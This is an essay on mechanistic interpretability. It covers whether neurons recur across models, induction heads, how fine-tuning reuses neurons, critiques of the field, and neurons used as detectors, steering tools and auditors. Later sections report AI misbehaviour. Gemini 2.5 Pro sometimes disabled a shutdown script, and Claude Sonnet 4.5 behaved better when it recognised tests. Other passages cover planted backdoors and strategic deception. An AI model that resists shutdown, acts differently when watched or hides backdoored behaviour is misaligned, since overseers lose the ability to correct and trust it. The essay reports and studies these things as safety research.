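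Two networks can also have something in common even when the correlation between their neurons is low. Cammarata's small image networks have a single car neuron, while the larger ones have neurons for specific kinds of car. If 5 per cent of images show a car, divided equally among ten kinds, the correlation between the general car neuron and a neuron for one kind is only 0.31. A researcher who required at least 0.5 would report no match, even though the ten specific neurons added together would match the general one perfectly.

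### Four image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, with scores between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for its best match in the same layer of another. Many neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5:

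| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

When Li and colleagues compared the image patches that most activated each neuron, the best-matched pairs looked nearly identical. So some neurons form reliably, while others seem specific to one network. Using mutual information, which can also detect relationships that aren't proportional, gave similar results.

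Li and colleagues then tested whether a few neurons together could match a neuron in another network when a single neuron couldn't. They trained a simple layer to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the networks' first layer and 2.5 in the second. The penalty hardly reduced accuracy in either layer. They concluded that small groups of neurons in each network cover the same set of directions, but that the networks divide those directions among their neurons differently. For example, one network might use six neurons for human faces and another five, which leaves one of the six without a match.

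Their method didn't find such groups in the deeper layers. Predictions from the third layer onwards were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues didn't fully understand why. The deeper layers may represent different things in different networks, or the prediction method may have been too simple.

### Five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made a stricter comparison of language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights and recorded every MLP neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. A neuron's best match could come from any layer of another copy.

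With so many neurons to choose from, some matches will look fairly good by chance. The researchers therefore also looked for each neuron's best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and subtracted that correlation:

excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average correlation of 0.8 with its best matches and 0.2 with the best mixtures has an excess of 0.6, so it qualifies. Of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, 1,253 qualified, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was also about 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small.

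Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, though they call this an open question. Their figures give the suggestion little support. Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, but its share of universal neurons is less than a third as high, so something other than size must be involved.

The low percentages are evidence against strong universality, especially because the copies had the same design and training data, which should make matches more likely. We expect fewer matches between models from different companies.

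The researchers acknowledge, though, that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. The correlation also covers every token, including the many on which a neuron is only weakly active. Suppose two neurons' strong firings match perfectly but account for only half of each neuron's variance, and the rest is unrelated. Their correlation would be 0.5, which would fall below the threshold once the researchers subtracted the baseline. Goodfire's work on a newer model suggests that weak activations mostly don't matter to its predictions. A comparison limited to strong firings, or to each neuron's effect on the output, might therefore find more counterparts.

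The neurons that did pass are also evidence that the neuron axes are special. If the axes were arbitrary, a random mixture of neurons would match a neuron in another model as well as a single neuron would, and the excess would be close to zero for every neuron. Neurons that matched well in one copy also usually matched well in all the others, which we wouldn't expect if the matches were coincidences.

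### What the recurring neurons do

Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. They were usually inactive but occasionally activated very strongly, as we would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. The activations of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve.

The most common kind of universal neuron responds to a single word or part of a word. Some respond to a letter of the alphabet and, less strongly, to words beginning with that letter. Eighteen of the 26 letters had such a neuron. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to a token's position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada.

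Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by how they affect the model's output. Some raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while others lower it. In all five copies, neurons that promote a set of tokens became more common from about halfway through the network, but neurons that suppress one outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters had much the same pattern. This is good evidence for weak universality, because the pattern includes many neurons without a close counterpart in another copy.

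One unusual neuron in the last layer has large outgoing weights but hardly favours any token over another. It seems to control how confident the model's predictions are. Before scoring the possible next tokens, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the neuron adds a large vector that barely affects the scores directly, the rescaling shrinks everything else, which narrows the gaps between the scores. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 2, so the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88 per cent. Halving the difference lowers this to 73 per cent. When the researchers artificially increased the neuron's activation, the model's predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They found an even clearer example in GPT-2 small, along with a neuron that has the opposite effect.

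*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study of five GPT-2 models, tracked when universal neurons form. They appeared early in training and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80 per cent remained universal at later stages. Removing them significantly increased the model's loss, so they are not just leftovers from early training. However, Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons typically have large weights, which is enough reason to expect that removing them would do damage.

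Gurnee and colleagues took their low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. The percentages alone don't show this, because a neuron that exists in only one model can still have a clear role in that model and affect its output. They are evidence, though, that researchers can't describe a neuron once and reuse the description for every model.

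### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

The best-known unit that recurs across language models is the induction head, which is an attention head rather than a neuron. If a text mentions "Anna Petrov" and later repeats "Anna", an induction head at the second "Anna" attends to "Petrov", the word that followed the first "Anna", and raises its probability as the next word.

Predicting "Petrov" when "Anna" appears again usually takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the position of "Petrov" records that "Anna" came just before. The later head attends to that position and copies "Petrov" from it. Researchers can test any transformer for such heads without matching heads between models. They give it a random sequence of tokens twice and check whether, during the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the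 current one the first time.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in more than 30 transformers of different sizes. The heads appeared in models with at least two layers, but not in those with one. They formed during a short period early in training, when the models also suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers showed by intervening on small models that the heads contributed to this ability, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

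Models of very different sizes develop a head with the same function, which supports weak universality better than almost any other result. But the test identifies heads by what they do, so it would also count heads that achieve the same result in different ways. The function may also sometimes be spread over several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found for attention to recent tokens.

### One algorithm with different parts

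Networks can share an algorithm without sharing any of the units that carry it out. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues showed this in small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One example is addition on a clock, where five hours after nine is two o'clock.

One way to do this is to turn each hour into an angle and add the angles. On an ordinary clock face each hour is worth 30 degrees, but a dial with 150 degrees per hour works just as well:

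| Dial | Angle for 9 | Angle for 5 | Sum | Angle for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° per hour | 270° | 150° | 420°, or 60° | 60° |
| 150° per hour | 270° | 30° | 300° | 300° |

Suppose one network uses the first dial and another uses the second, and each has neurons whose activations follow the cosine of an angle on its dial. The correlation between a neuron in the first network and a neuron in the second is exactly zero over the 12 hours. A researcher who only matched activations would conclude that the networks had nothing in common, even though they use the same algorithm.

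Chughtai and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learn for these tasks, but which of these circuits a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for universality. It is still quite encouraging for someone who wants to understand a new network, because they know which circuits to look for.

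Even the algorithm can vary between networks. Gurnee and colleagues cite two studies of toy models that found more than one algorithm for the same task. So a researcher who knows how one network solves a problem has a good hypothesis about how another solves it, but still has to test it.

### A detector first noticed in artificial networks

Brains are a harder test, because they differ from artificial networks in both their structure and how they learn. Curve detectors are weak evidence here, since neuroscientists already believed that brains had them, and researchers may have found them in artificial networks partly because they were looking for them.

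High-low frequency detectors are more interesting because nobody expected them. These neurons respond when one side of a small area of an image has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They help find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. Olah and colleagues saw them in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if a feature were first found in artificial networks and then by biologists. Some neuroscientists suggested these detectors as a candidate.

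In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported closely related cells in mice. They trained an artificial network to predict how cells in the primary visual cortex respond to images, used it to create varied images that should excite a particular cell, and confirmed the effect by showing the images to mice. For many cells, one part of their area of the visual field had to contain a fixed pattern and the other a texture, which could be in any position. In natural images that excited the cells, the boundary between the two parts tended to fall on the edge of an object, where fine detail met coarser detail.

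The match is imperfect, because the cells are defined by how much variation each side tolerates, not simply by fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. But a brain and several artificial networks seem to detect edges in a similar way, so this kind of unit is unlikely to be an accident of one training method. The result concerns early vision, where image networks also resemble each other most. It provides little evidence about whether a language model's neurons for medicine or Canada have counterparts elsewhere.

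### Learned features across models

Even if neurons in different models rarely match, learned features might. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reported that the features from its early sparse autoencoders were "largely universal between different models", so findings about one model might apply to others.

Later work makes comparisons between networks harder to interpret, because two autoencoders trained on the *same* network often learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. If two autoencoders trained on one network share only 30 per cent of their features, and autoencoders trained on two different networks share 25 per cent, the networks may be almost as similar as the method could detect. Researchers therefore need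 to compare the overlap between networks with the overlap between repeated runs on one network.

*SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary of features for several language models. Each feature has the same entry in every model, so researchers don't need to match features afterwards. But some features will be shared for uninteresting reasons, since autoencoders find features for single words even in networks with random weights. A shared feature for a more abstract property, such as sarcasm, would be better evidence that two models had learned the same thing. A version of one of the models with random weights would be a useful control.

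The evidence supports weak universality much better than strong universality. Close counterparts are common in the first layers of image networks, but only a few per cent of neurons in small language models have them. Recurring kinds of neurons, attention heads and algorithms are much easier to find. Researchers who study one model therefore mainly learn what to look for in the next one and how to test for it.

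Researchers will still need to describe individual neurons anew for each separately trained model. This was a bigger problem in 2020, when people did the work by hand, than it is now that AI agents can run the experiments and write the descriptions.

### When training continues

Developers often fine-tune an existing model rather than train a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Each neuron keeps its position in the network, so researchers can easily match neurons between the original and fine-tuned models. They only need to check whether each neuron still has the same role.

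Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired during the original training. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had a backdoor, in which a particular trigger causes unwanted behaviour. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated outputs. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

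It makes sense that a fine-tuned model would reuse neurons from its base model. Suppose the base model has a neuron that promotes words of praise, and a developer fine-tunes the model to flatter its users. Training could build a new neuron for flattery, but making the existing one fire in more situations would take a smaller change. That neuron would still promote words of praise, but earlier descriptions of when it fires would be out of date.

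Other studies support the same conclusion. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* found that fine-tuning on artificial tasks rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to reason at length, which often backtracks to reconsider an earlier step. Adding a direction found in the base model's residual stream made the fine-tuned model backtrack, so the direction existed before fine-tuning, although the word "repurposes" in the title suggests that its role changed.

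A fine-tuned model inherits its neurons from its base model, so these results don't support universality between separately trained networks. But inheritance is useful in practice, because one set of neuron descriptions might work for a base model and all the models fine-tuned from it. Anyone who reuses descriptions should first recheck the neurons whose weights or activations have changed most.

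## Does knowledge of the parts add up to useful knowledge of the whole?

Researchers could accurately describe every neuron in a language model and still be unable to predict whether the model will lie to a user. Some critics conclude that studying parts is the wrong way to learn about a network, even if the parts are good units to study. Whether the critics are right depends on what researchers want to use the knowledge for.

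The most ambitious aim is a complete account of a network, which would let someone rule out, for example, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. This requires a fixed set of units that leaves nothing out. Neurons and attention heads come close, because they make up the whole network apart from a few simple steps, such as turning tokens into numbers and back. Learned features leave out the reconstruction error, the part of the network's activity they fail to capture, which could contain something important.

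Explaining one behaviour is a smaller task than explaining the whole network. Researchers still need units that the behaviour depends on and that people can understand, but they can use neurons for one behaviour and learned features for another.

To build a working tool, such as a detector for harmful text, developers can use any unit that works on the inputs the tool will receive, even if they don't know what else the unit does.

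### Traffic jams and neurons

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott reject the most ambitious aim. They blame the field's lack of results on "a flawed foundational assumption" and regard neural networks as complex systems, whose behaviour as a whole isn't visible in their parts.

Traffic is an example of such a system. A jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and nobody would discover this by taking a car apart. But someone who knows how drivers react to the car in front can simulate 100 drivers on a road and watch a jam form. The jam therefore follows from the parts together with how they affect each other.

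So the argument works well against a list of neuron descriptions, and less well against circuits, which include the connections between neurons. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, make much the same complaint as Hendrycks and Hiscott. They think that divide-and-conquer explanations of AI systems fail to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding this. Yet they recommend more mechanistic research, with the coordinated strategies that biologists use to find out how the parts of an organism work together.

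A stronger version of the complexity argument is that the quickest way to find out what a complex system will do is to run it. Running a language model is easy, but nobody can run it on every possible prompt. Knowledge of its parts would be most valuable if we could use it to identify which untried prompts to worry about. Knowledge of the bracket-counting circuit made this possible for long lists, but it is much less clear how often anyone could do the same for a large model.

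Cammarata calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands. One test would be to give him new photographs and ask him to predict which ones the network will misclassify, and as what. If he did no better than someone who had only seen a list of the network's past mistakes, his knowledge of its neurons wouldn't be adding much.

### What would it take to study 459,000 neurons?

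Even if the parts do explain the whole, the explanation might be too long for anyone to understand. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Here are some rough estimates of what it would take to cover them:

| Task | Cost for all the neurons |
|---|---|
| Study them as closely as the curve detectors (say, ten neurons in three months) | More than 11,000 years for one person |
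| Spend ten minutes on each | About 38 working years |
| Read a 20-word description of each | 9.2 million words, or about 15 working weeks |
| Check every pair of neurons in different layers for a connection | 102 billion pairs |

AI has already made the descriptions easier to produce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write them, and released a description of every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. By automated measures, these were about as good as a human expert's.

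Coverage elsewhere is less complete. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, offered 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Even if each explanation covers a different neuron, at least 85 per cent of the neurons don't have one.

The number of neuron pairs, in the last row of the table, is a bigger problem than the descriptions. Most of the 102 billion pairs surely don't matter, but a complete account requires knowing which ones do. A neuron's effect on a later neuron can also pass through attention heads, so it may depend on the rest of the prompt. The problem grows with model size, since larger models need more neurons on each token, as inneratom-ai found.

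One reply is that an account can be useful without anyone reading all of it. People use digital maps every day without memorising the world's road network. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer could look up the relevant neurons and ignore the rest. This reply is convincing for explanations of a single behaviour, if that behaviour has a short explanation. So far, in the largest survey, small groups of neurons account for part of the model's computation on only 10.3 per cent of passages.

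The reply doesn't work when researchers want to rule something out. To establish that nothing in a model makes it deceive users, they would need every relevant description to be right. If 5 per cent of the descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B were wrong, about 23,000 neurons would be misdescribed, and nobody would know which ones.

AI agents can do much of the labour of producing a complete account, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, and they could also search the results for anything suspicious. The account would still be just as long, though, so people who rely on agents to search it may end up trusting one model's summary of another model without being able to check most of it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

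### Have years of work produced anything useful?

In the spring of 2025, researchers had different expectations of the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He thought looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He thought it might also allow models to be used for tasks such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations. The month before, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

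The team had tested them on the practical task of recognising prompts with harmful intent. The simplest method was an ordinary probe, trained on a model's activations for labelled examples. Another probe could use only a few learned features. The researchers expected the second kind to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to depend on quirks of its training examples. Instead, the ordinary probes did better, including on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

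That result makes sense if we only want a tool. A probe can use whichever direction best separates the labelled examples, while an autoencoder learns its directions before anyone specifies the task, and it loses some information. Anthropic had reached a similar view in 2024 from work on classifiers for text about biological weapons. Learned features had advantages in a few situations, but raw activations were a strong and much simpler alternative.

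*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains what DeepMind's team learned from this. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurate and sparse the reconstructions were. Those measures improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. The team now prefers "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that should indicate progress towards a real goal.

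Their main example is from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, largely because it could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Most people would probably call this result useful, but it didn't require anything close to a complete account of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a simpler way of finding the direction.

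Researchers sometimes don't need to examine a model's internals to explain its behaviour. In another DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the behaviour came from confusion over conflicting instructions. When they stated clearly that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

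These cases count against sparse autoencoders as all-purpose tools, and they set a standard that neurons should also have to meet. They are weaker evidence against studying parts to *discover* things, because a probe can find only the concepts its training examples are labelled for. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders powerful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and cite work that used them to extract a model's hidden goal. They say they can't rule out success for more ambitious research, but Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead".

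Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of how models think at other levels of abstraction.

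But Lindsey's reasons don't support Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism about looking inside models. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. The method that explained Gemini's behaviour may therefore stop working, and researchers will need ways to read activations directly. Both teams have moved away from a complete account as a near-term goal.

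### Starting from the behaviour

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study networks from the top down. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers can start with a part and look for its role, or start with a role and look for the parts that fill it. Andy Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, developed the second approach in 2023 under the name representation engineering.

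Suppose we want to know whether a model is being honest. We give it many pairs of prompts, one asking for an honest answer and the other for a lie, and record its residual stream each time. In the simplest version of the method, we then subtract one average from the other:

v = (average on honest prompts) − (average on dishonest prompts)

If the average state is (3, 1) for honesty and (1, 2) for lying, the difference is v = (2, −1). To monitor a new state x, we calculate v · x. The honesty average scores 5 and the lying average scores 0. A state of (2, 1) scores 3, so it looks more like honesty, while a state of (1, 3) scores −1 and looks more like lying. To steer the model, we add a multiple of v to its residual stream. Zou describes both uses in *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, and also mentions training a model towards a target in its internal representations. He reports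 progress on problems such as hallucination and power-seeking.

The unit here is a direction, or sometimes a group of directions, so it doesn't matter that the residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary. We also don't need to know which neurons put the information there.

The weakness is that v contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, so if the honest prompts are also more polite, v will partly measure politeness. Tests on similar prompts won't reveal the mistake. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to catch a model that deceived people strategically.

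Neurons could help to check for this. Because a neuron always writes along w_out, its direct contribution to the honesty score is

activation × (w_out · v)

If the neurons with the largest contributions promoted "please" and "thank you", we would have good reason to distrust the detector. We could check this without knowing what the other hundreds of thousands of neurons do, so the top-down approach doesn't make knowledge of the parts useless.

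### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open models could do useful work without further training or labelled examples. DeepMind's team had earlier run the same kind of practical test on sparse autoencoders.

The researchers chose among hundreds of thousands of neurons using each one's top passages, automated description and J-lens readout. Either a Claude agent made the choice, or a simple search picked the neurons for which this information best matched the researchers' target.

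They then compared the neurons with other ways of detecting harmful text:

| Alternative | What it needs | How the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A list of words | Generally better |
| Similarity search | A query to compare with each text | Generally better |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples | Usually worse |

Beating the two searches is a useful result because it suggests that the neurons respond to more than a text's words or general subject. A search for "bomb" would flag a history of the Second World War and miss bomb-making instructions that never use the word. To predict what comes next, the model has to compute more than the words and subject of a text, and some of its neurons apparently encode the result.

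But anyone with labelled examples should usually train a classifier. Neurons are most attractive when there are no examples yet, perhaps because a new kind of misuse has just appeared. Even this advantage may not last, because a language model can now write thousands of labelled examples quickly. A fairer comparison would be between neurons and a classifier trained on such examples, which also requires no human labelling.

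Other researchers have built a detector from neurons identified by their effects on safety. According to *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), the activations of these "safety neurons" can predict whether a response will contain harmful content before the model writes it. The researchers also found that many of the same neurons matter for helpfulness, but with different patterns of activation. When they set the shared neurons to the pattern for helpfulness, the model became less safe, and when they used the pattern for safety, it became less helpful. Labelling each neuron a "safety neuron" would not capture this, because the effect depends on the pattern across the group.

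### Neurons as steering vectors

In the trial, neurons worked best for steering. Most steering methods need examples to calculate a direction, as in the honesty case. A neuron's direction, w_out, is already in the weights, so researchers only have to choose a neuron and add a multiple of its w_out to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that this changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

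The result is impressive because the trained methods could adapt their directions to the task. A model like Llama 3.1 8B has around 459,000 neurons, and each provides a direction that can be used with either sign, so one of them may well be close to what a trained method would find. Trying them all and keeping the best would have been a form of training. Shone and Dunlap instead chose neurons using information about what activates them and what they write, so the success is also evidence that this information is accurate enough to act on.

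Researchers can now test every neuron in a model, at least crudely. The *Neuron Persona Library* tested the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B one at a time, pushing the model along each neuron's output direction and then the opposite way, and asking it "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases, about 4 per cent, the model answered that it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

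This doesn't mean that Qwen has a smallpox neuron in any useful sense. The first push added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream, and the makers reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. A neuron might never add anything that large by itself. Such a push is fine for a tool if it has the desired effect and few others, but as evidence about how the model normally works, it fails the requirement that experimenters use values in the part's natural range.

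### Looking for hidden behaviour

Studying neurons may be most useful for auditing, because an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger. But the training that created the backdoor also changed the weights, and those changes are there whatever prompt the auditor tries.

Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals to find the neurons behind the planted flaws, and built auditing methods that detect such flaws from the weights. For example, if the neurons that changed most all promote insults, the auditor has a good idea of what the model was trained to do, even without knowing what triggers the insults.

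Neurons are especially convenient for this because both models have the same ones. An auditor who used learned features would have to either train one dictionary for both models or match features across two dictionaries, and then work out which differences came from the models and which from the dictionaries.

The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours, but the researchers had planted those behaviours and had the original model for comparison. Most fine-tuning is harmless but also changes many neurons. A good further test would give the auditor an unlabelled mix of flawed and harmless models and count the false alarms.

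Neurons also compete here with a method that doesn't divide the network into units. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents written explanations of a model's whole activation vector. Agents with these explanations did better than the baselines on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. The explanations come from another trained model and may be partly made up, whereas a neuron's weights are part of the model under investigation. The obvious next experiment is to give agents neurons, written explanations or both, and see which group finds the most planted flaws.
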